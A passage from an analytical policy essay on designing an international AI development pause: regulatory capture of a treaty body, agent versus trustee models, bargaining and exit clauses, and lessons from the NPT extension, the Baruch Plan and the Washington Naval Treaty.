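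The farmers' success shows that the regulated industry does not always win, and here the railways were using regulation against a competitor. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with that idea. A critique in ProMarket, an online magazine from Stigler's university, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five main weaknesses. Another assessment in ProMarket (2021) reports that economists soon replaced the strong version of the theory with one in which several interests compete. Officials will hear from the industry in any case, but everyone else has to organise to be heard.

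The public may be less well organised on AI than its support for a pause suggests. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and the building of data centres to allow time for safeguards, but complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the important decisions in private. Stigler's theory explains how both can be true, because politicians respond to how strongly people feel as well as to how many agree. The possible harm from AI is much larger than $25 a person, but it is uncertain, and few voters would spend ten years following a technical argument about a compute cap.

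Capture by companies could also prolong a pause. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep out new competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not admitted any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the owners of the 50 to 100 models above the cap could keep using them, but a newcomer could not train an equivalent. An established company might therefore lobby to keep the cap and obtain exemptions for itself.

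### Agents and trustees

Governments that create a later body must decide how closely to control it. Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a *principal* to an *agent*, which the principal can revoke. An agent can let its principal down by making too little effort or by moving policy towards its own preferences.

They also distinguish the freedom an agent's instructions give it from the freedom it has in practice. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little real independence. The inspectors of an AI pause could be in the same position.

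Close control makes sense if governments want expertise or speed, but less so if they want others to believe a promise, because an obedient agent will also help them break it. Majone (2000) proposed independent agencies as a remedy when politics undermined the credibility of European regulation. Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, treats such bodies as holding power in trust. A *trustee* acts on behalf of a beneficiary and follows professional judgement instead of orders. Alter, in *Agents or Trustees?*, argues that when international courts are trustees, governments find it harder to influence them by threatening to rewrite their mandates.

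Legislators do not always give trustees the freedom that this theory recommends. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions that gave powers to the European Commission, and compared delegation for efficiency with delegation for credibility. To his surprise, legal constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility. Politicians may constrain a body because they have given it an important decision.

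European rules on genetically modified organisms show what can happen when people disagree about which kind of body they have created. Skogstad (2008) found that the process was supposed to win public acceptance by keeping regulators answerable as agents, but that the trustee model had come to prevail while scientists were still debating the environmental risks. An AI body could easily face the same conflict between experts who consider themselves trustees for humanity and governments that expect them to follow instructions.

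### Where an AI body would be vulnerable

Many of the people best able to test advanced AI work for the companies that build it, or hold shares in them. A later body would need their knowledge, as the ozone panels needed experts from the chemical industry. Finke encourages leading companies to turn their own rules for releasing models into conditions that an international agreement could use. That would give negotiators a detailed draft written by people who understand the systems, but it would also let companies choose the tests their own products must pass. A later body should therefore treat such drafts as evidence from an interested party.

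The United States and China would be in charge, but they also lead the AI industry, and each would want its companies to do well. Hawkins and colleagues note that outside groups can lobby the principals or go directly to the agent. In the MIRI draft's council, an AI company could block a rule by winning over one government, but it would need both to get a rule adopted.

The MIRI draft makes it difficult to remove a biased Director-General. The council can recall the Director-General, who heads the technical body, but its active decisions require consensus, so a recall probably needs the support of both countries. A Director-General who favoured one country could therefore count on it to block a recall until the four-year term ended. Reappointment also needs the support of both, which gives a Director-General who wants another term a reason to avoid proposals that either would dislike. This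 might make the Director-General too cautious even if neither government applied pressure.

The staff might also gain from keeping the pause. If it ended completely, most of the inspectors would lose their jobs and the organisation would lose its budget. The staff might still accept a series of small increases in the cap, which would keep them busy for years, but they would have more reason to resist the final step, in which monitoring ends. Campaigners who opposed advanced AI on principle could encourage this resistance by supplying experts and publicity.

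In the historical cases, possible signs of industry influence appear mostly in exemptions, contracts and classifications. American growers kept receiving methyl bromide while companies held large stocks of it. A mining company had its exploration contract extended while seeking permission elsewhere. NIH, which wanted to fund research, decided which projects were risky enough for review. None of this proves capture, but such decisions attract less attention than a vote on the main rule. In an AI pause, the equivalent decisions would be which medical models to exempt and which training techniques to approve. Drafters should protect those decisions as carefully as the cap.

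### Remedies for capture

Stigler doubted that preaching to regulators would change them, and thought reformers had to change the regulators' political support and reward them for something other than serving the industry. For an AI body, this suggests long, non-renewable terms and limits on working for an AI company afterwards. Contributions could follow a fixed formula, so that no member could threaten the budget each year. In the MIRI draft, the council adopts the budget by consensus, which would let either government block the body's funding.

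Control over appointments can undermine these protections. *Agents, trustees, and international courts* (Elsig and Pollack, 2012) studies how governments use the selection of judges at the World Trade Organization to influence its decisions. The United States later blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 the WTO's appeals court had too few judges to hear a case. If the members of an AI pause cannot agree on a new Director-General, a deputy chosen in advance should take over until they do.

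Strict limits on conflicts of interest would exclude many of the best-informed experts. A later body could instead let company employees give evidence and help design tests, but not vote on the results. The same limits should apply to people employed by groups that campaign against AI. Disclosure alone is weaker, because governments may know that an expert owns shares but not how far to discount the expert's advice.

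Published reasons would make it easier for outsiders to notice bad decisions, which would help with the problem Stigler described. The MIRI draft provides for little disclosure. The technical body *may* give members a summary of its test results, and it may release details to the public if the Director-General thinks this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Some secrecy is justified, since test results could reveal commercial secrets or help someone misuse a model. But Scher and colleagues themselves observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports despite its duty to protect industrial secrets. An AI body could publish its reasons and any dissenting opinions, and keep only the sensitive data confidential.

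*Rival expert panels* would make it harder for one interest to control the evidence. If American and Chinese panels with opposite incentives both found a system safe, their agreement would be stronger evidence than either finding alone. Suppose each panel wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve cuts the share of unsafe systems that pass from 20 to 4 per cent, but it also cuts the share of safe systems that pass from 80 to 64 per cent. The panels would probably share some mistakes because they would read the same research, so the protection would be weaker than in this example.

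### The price of independence

The rival panels illustrate a more general conflict between preventing capture and avoiding deadlock. Each extra required approval makes it harder for a captured official to relax the limits, but it also lets someone else block a sensible change. Removing approvals reduces deadlock but makes the remaining decision-makers more valuable to capture.

Independence has a similar drawback, because officials whom no government can dismiss are harder to correct as well as harder to bully. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) treats accountability as a problem of institutional design. Officials can have secure jobs and still have to publish their reasons, answer questions and accept court review. Such checks work best when people can reverse a bad decision. If an independent body raised the cap too far and someone copied a dangerous model,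 a later review would come too late.

The body therefore needs more freedom to tighten limits than to loosen them. It could lower the cap or stop a training run on its own authority, because a mistake would mainly waste time and money. It would need approval from governments to raise the cap substantially. A captured or timid staff could use this arrangement to obstruct resumption, so governments should be able to overturn a reduction by a qualified majority. The two great powers could still block a large increase, and no voting rule can remove that veto if neither country would join without it.

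### How far the evidence goes

The table has only eight historical cases, chosen because they resemble an AI pause, and a random sample of treaties might look different. The table also leaves out any pauses that governments may have abandoned before signing because they feared deadlock. The cases are not independent, since many of the same governments took part in several of them.

Each result has several possible explanations. The ozone parties had a good voting procedure, but they also had affordable substitutes, trade restrictions and a fund. The gene-splicing scientists decided quickly, but the danger was probably small. The arithmetic of thresholds and defaults does not depend on these cases. The claims about capture, however, rest on a few disputed episodes and on theories that economists and political scientists developed mainly for national regulators and European institutions.

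None of the historical bodies had to restrain an industry growing as fast as AI, or one whose mistakes might threaten everybody. In the one recent halt involving AI itself, the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. That halt affected models already in use and involved only one government, so it is closer to the American pauses in virus research than to a treaty between rivals.

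## How states can commit themselves to terms they do not yet know

The US government can stop funding a laboratory's research, but nobody has comparable power over the United States or China. So if a pause between them has no resumption rule, each government must decide whether to join knowing that the later rule may hurt it, and then whether to obey the rule if it does. The second decision affects the first, because a government that expects its rival to break an unwelcome rule has less reason to stop its own companies.

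### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

In the 1980s many political scientists compared cooperation between states to a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. Each of two players gains by cheating once, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players who expect to meet many times can deter each other by threatening to stop cooperating if the other cheats, so caring about the future should make cooperation easier.

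Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes the deal harder to reach. Governments must choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce one, and if they will be bound by the terms for decades, better terms are worth a long wait. In his model, two states each hold out for the version they prefer until one gives in.

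Suppose, with invented figures, that cooperation is worth 1 a year in total and that the only possible deals split it 60–40 one way or the other. Each state also loses 0.1 a year while they argue. Holding out therefore costs a state 0.5 a year, which is the 0.4 it could have by conceding plus the 0.1. If the other side gives in, it gains an extra 0.2 a year for as long as the deal lasts. When neither knows who will concede first, the model gives each state's rate of conceding as

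cost of holding out for a year ÷ total value of the better terms.

If they expect the deal to last two years, the better terms are worth 0.4, and the average standoff lasts about five months. If they expect it to last 20 years, the better terms are worth 4, and the average standoff lasts four years.

Fearon can offer only broad comparisons as evidence, because a leader's concern for the future is hard to measure. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would last a long time, often produce long stalemates, while governments quickly settle short-term matters such as joint intervention in currency markets. Deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves were largely useless. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the US president's negotiating authority from Congress was about to expire.

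One argument for postponing the resumption rule is that governments would then have their long dispute over it with the pause already in force. But they would still bargain hard at the start over the later body's votes and staff, because these will shape the rule. The United States and China would also lack a pressure that speeds up negotiations with more parties, which is the threat to go ahead without a holdout. France and Germany could threaten to make their own arrangement when talks with Britain on the Single European Act stalled, but neither the United States nor China can credibly threaten to pause without the other.

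### When power is shifting

Two governments may agree on terms and still fail to conclude a deal. Fearon (1995) argues that states may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain that both prefer to conflict. Tingley describes the most relevant version of this problem, in which one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. The other side may then choose a wasteful confrontation now, and it is more tempted to do so the more it values the future. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) attributes many such breakdowns to large, rapid shifts in power.

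A hypothetical example shows why speed matters. Country A leads country B, and advanced AI will be worth 10 in each of the next two years. A can break off talks and race, which secures it 7 a year but makes each country lose 1. If A waits, B will catch up by the second year and can then limit A to 2.

The most B can offer is everything in the first year, so A can get at most 10 + 2 = 12 by waiting. Racing gives A 14 − 1 = 13 and leaves B with 5. Both would prefer to racing a deal that gave A 6.75 a year, for a total of 13.5, and B a total of 6.5. But B would do better by breaking that deal in the second year, so A does not believe the promise and races. If B caught up more slowly, so that A could still get 4 in the second year, A could get as much as 14 by waiting, and they could make a deal.

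Resuming development could shift power quickly. If the parties raised the compute cap tenfold, the country with more spare chips could use the new allowance first. Threats to retaliate in kind would then be less useful, because the country that fell behind might be unable to carry them out. States will therefore find it easier to obey a resumption rule they dislike if no single increase can give either side a decisive lead.

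### Short terms and the right to leave

Governments often handle uncertainty by making an agreement temporary. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that do not know how an agreement will divide the gains but learn more about this while it is in force. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Renegotiation is less valuable when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn little about how it is working.

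An AI pause would have this second difficulty. Five years without a serious incident might be due to the cap, better safety research or luck. Governments could more easily see whether the pause had let a rival catch up. They might therefore become surer of whom resumption would favour without learning whether resuming was safe.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of agreements and found that greater uncertainty is associated with limited duration. Onderco reports in *Networked Nonproliferation* that about half of security treaties have a time limit, which averages five years, so Finke's five-year limit is typical. In Fearon's model, shorter agreements also reduce what governments can gain by holding out. However, Harstad found that frequent renegotiation of climate treaties discourages investment.

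A right to withdraw gives each government its own way out of a treaty. Koremenos and Allison Nau, in the study Finke used for notice periods, drew a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that 60 per cent of them had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of the treaties were between two parties, so treaties with many parties may follow a different pattern.

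Koremenos and Nau distinguished notice periods, which run from when a government announces it will leave a treaty until it leaves, from waiting periods at the start of a treaty, when nobody may leave. Notice periods tended to be longer where members had reason to cheat, and waiting periods where a government might later be tempted to go back on its own commitment. A pause would have both problems, so by this pattern it should have long notice and waiting periods. Finke's proposal has four months' notice and no waiting period.

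Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, members could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years and then had to wait another 12 months. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. Joe Biden won and rejoined the agreement, so the United States was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). The delay gave voters a chance to reverse the decision, but it could not stop a determined government from leaving, and the United States later gave notice again (Finke).

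Withdrawal is uncommon. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and only 191 of the treaties had lost a member. The count probably understates the risk for an AI pause, since few treaties require a government to give up anything as valuable as AI development. The option to leave can also change a treaty even if no member leaves permanently. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to put pressure on their members, and later rejoined both.

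Drafters could omit the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state could then leave only if the parties had intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outside country coming close to advanced AI might qualify. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and they would have foreseen this one if they had read Finke's proposal.

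### A treaty that left its own length open

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires its other members to have none. The first American and Soviet drafts set no end date. Some of America's European allies objected because they could not tell how the treaty would affect their security or industries. The Italian delegate warned against locking future generations in an "iron corset". Italy wanted a renewable fixed term with an easy exit at the end, and Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The Soviet Union rejected the easy exit, and the negotiators settled on 25 years followed by a conference.

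Article X of the treaty let that conference decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The conference had no option to end the treaty, so governments knew the range of results when they joined. Hart and Moore later recommended a similar approach for contracts. However, Article X did not specify what would happen if no majority formed.

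By 1995 the Europeans no longer objected. The United States had given them military help and security guarantees, and in several countries nuclear weapons had come to seem undesirable. Opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. One alternative was a "green-light" extension, under which a majority would have to approve each new period. Another was a "red-light" extension, under which the treaty would continue unless a majority stopped it.

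Delegates to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference could not agree on how to hold a vote on extending the treaty. Meanwhile, Canada collected signatures for a permanent extension and had at least 90 by the third week, more than half of the 179 parties. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, then asked delegates to agree only that a majority existed, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. On 11 May the conference decided that, "as a majority exists", the treaty would continue indefinitely. A bare majority would have been enough, but the parties wanted consensus if possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*.

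The extension was part of a package in which the parties also strengthened their five-yearly reviews, adopted a set of principles and objectives, and passed a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The objectives included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and steady cuts in nuclear arsenals. Some parties regarded the extension as conditional on these promises, but the treaty would not lapse if governments broke them.

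Governments adopted a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Arab states told the NPT Preparatory Committee they were concerned about the lack of progress on the Middle East. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement was still insisting that the NPT's permanence did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals forever. An opinion article in InDepthNews (2026) reports that drafters had removed a sentence to that effect from the text under negotiation at that year's review conference.

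The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, disagree. They expect the treaty to last because nearly all governments want to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. They accept that governments fell well short of the pledges they made in 1995, 2000 and 2010, but attribute the latest failure directly to a dispute between the United States and Iran.

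In 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best bargaining tool in return for promises that carried no penalty if broken. A green-light extension would have kept the pressure on the nuclear powers, but might have ended a treaty that most members valued. Members of an AI pause would face a similar choice in deciding whether to let it continue indefinitely in return for a promise to write a resumption rule. If they agreed, they would need a penalty for breaking that promise that was less damaging than ending the pause.

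### The Baruch Plan and the timing of stages

The United States had offered a more ambitious plan in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, including the supply of uranium. The authority would take control in stages. The United States would wait until the system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had. No country could veto the punishment of violators.

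Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet reply five days later. He wanted all countries to first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its Security Council veto.

The two sides also had to settle who would declare one stage finished and the next begun. Under the American proposals, this was up to the Commission, and most of its members usually sided with the United States. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project, then waited for that majority to decide that American disarmament was due. If the United States had given up its bombs first, it would have been relying on a Soviet promise it could not check.

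On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Security Council could not adopt it over a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

A better timetable might not have saved the plan, because Stalin may never have been willing to stop the Soviet project. But the dispute shows that governments can know the order of the stages and still reject a treaty because they distrust whoever sets the dates. The MIRI draft would avoid the Soviet objection by giving the United States and China equal power over each increase in the cap. But Baruch's objection would then apply, since either government could protect itself with a veto.

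### What each safeguard would cost

*Mutual vetoes* reassure a government that fears a lax resumption rule but not one that fears an endless pause, and they make deadlock more likely. They also do little to make governments comply, because a country that can veto a new cap may still leave or cheat.

*Notice periods* protect the members that stay. A government planning to race could use Finke's four-month notice period to prepare. The MIRI draft, which requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of chips, would protect the others better, but Helfer warns that governments may refuse to join a treaty that is too hard to leave, or may break it when it becomes more burdensome. A great power would lose less by keeping its chips and breaking the treaty than by leaving lawfully.

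A moderate version would combine a waiting period of a few years with 12 months' notice, during which inspectors would seal large clusters but not confiscate them. Governments would be more likely to accept this, but the other states would have to be ready for when the seals came off.

Trade treaties often let members suspend their obligations temporarily. Governments used one such clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 150 times between 1950 and 1994. A similar clause would suit an AI pause poorly. A country can remove an emergency tariff the following year, but a few months' suspension of a pause could give it enough time to train a powerful model, which it would keep.

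*Small, reversible steps* address the fear that one bad decision will be final. They also shorten the bargaining in Fearon's model, because a modest two-year increase in the cap is not worth a long standoff. However, governments must negotiate each step, which creates a new chance for hold-up each time. The steps are also not fully reversible, because researchers would keep what they had learned from the new models after the cap was lowered, even if the models never left monitored data centres.

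*Shared access to benefits* is meant for countries that fear others will get rich from AI while they wait. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The NPT made a similar offer of peaceful nuclear energy. But the country that controls the best systems could later cut off access, just as it could refuse to share its profits. Data centres on members' own territory would be harder to take away, but they would spread computing power that a member could misuse if it left the agreement.

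*Hardware that needs several parties' approval*, such as chips that need digital keys from both the United States and China, would directly address the fear of cheating. But it would also create a new kind of hold-up problem. If every use of a chip required both keys, either government could threaten to shut down its rival's AI services in an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan.

A lock that covered only training above the cap would be less dangerous. Governments could also give a third key to a neutral body and require any two of the three keys, so that neither country could block training alone, but each would fear that the neutral body would side with its rival. Chips without locks already exist, and a country with its own factories could secretly make more, so the locks would have to supplement inspections.

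*Principles fixed now* reassure a government that fears the later body will change the purpose of the pause, as many whaling countries think happened to them. Drafters could list the dangers that justify the pause and promise that development will resume once the members have dealt with them. The promises of 1995 show that such a text achieves little when those who ignore it face no consequences.

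Limiting the later body to a short list of choices, like the one in Article X of the NPT, would help. Every two years, for example, it might have to choose whether to keep, double or halve the cap, and give its reasons in terms of the listed dangers. Governments would then know the worst that could happen at each decision. But the body would have less flexibility, and a major discovery might call for a much larger change.

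### The leader's fear and the follower's fear

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. The US government might still sign, because its lead of about seven months may soon be gone anyway. But if it believed that AI was about to speed up AI research, it might expect that lead to be decisive and refuse to give it up.

American leaders reasoned in much the same way in the 1950s. In 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely. He preferred to hold out because he considered the greater American potential "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". American leaders also complained that they could not verify Soviet disarmament, but Fearon finds that this was not the main obstacle to an agreement. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s, first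 over a ban on atmospheric tests, which each side could easily detect.

A government that is behind has reason to fear that a pause will keep it there. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's battleship tonnage to 60 per cent of the American or British level. Japan could not afford an unlimited race, and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the treaty, which then lapsed for every member at the end of 1936. Finke counts the treaty as a relative success, and it slowed battleship building for more than a decade. But the fixed ratio gave Japan a reason to leave once it thought it could do better without one.

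The MIRI draft would be better for the country that is behind. Because the same low cap would bind both countries, American developers could not extend their lead by training larger models, but the United States would still have more chips when the limits were lifted. China might therefore readily accept the pause and then resist resumption until it had caught up in chips. The United States could foresee this and refuse to sign.

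The exit clause each country would accept depends partly on how it expects its power to change. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up more by accepting high exit costs. If the United States and China each expected to gain on the other, both would want an easy exit, and neither could then rely on the other to stay. If each privately expected to fall behind, both might welcome the MIRI draft's harsh terms.

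Drafters could make the first increases in the cap less threatening by giving China and the United States equal allowances. For two years after the cap rose, each country could be allowed the same number of training runs at the new level, however many chips it owned. China would not have to fear an immediate American surge, and the United States would keep its chips and the right to use them more fully later. American companies would dislike a quota that left some of their chips idle, and their government would probably accept it only if it feared an unsafe race more than it valued a few months' lead.
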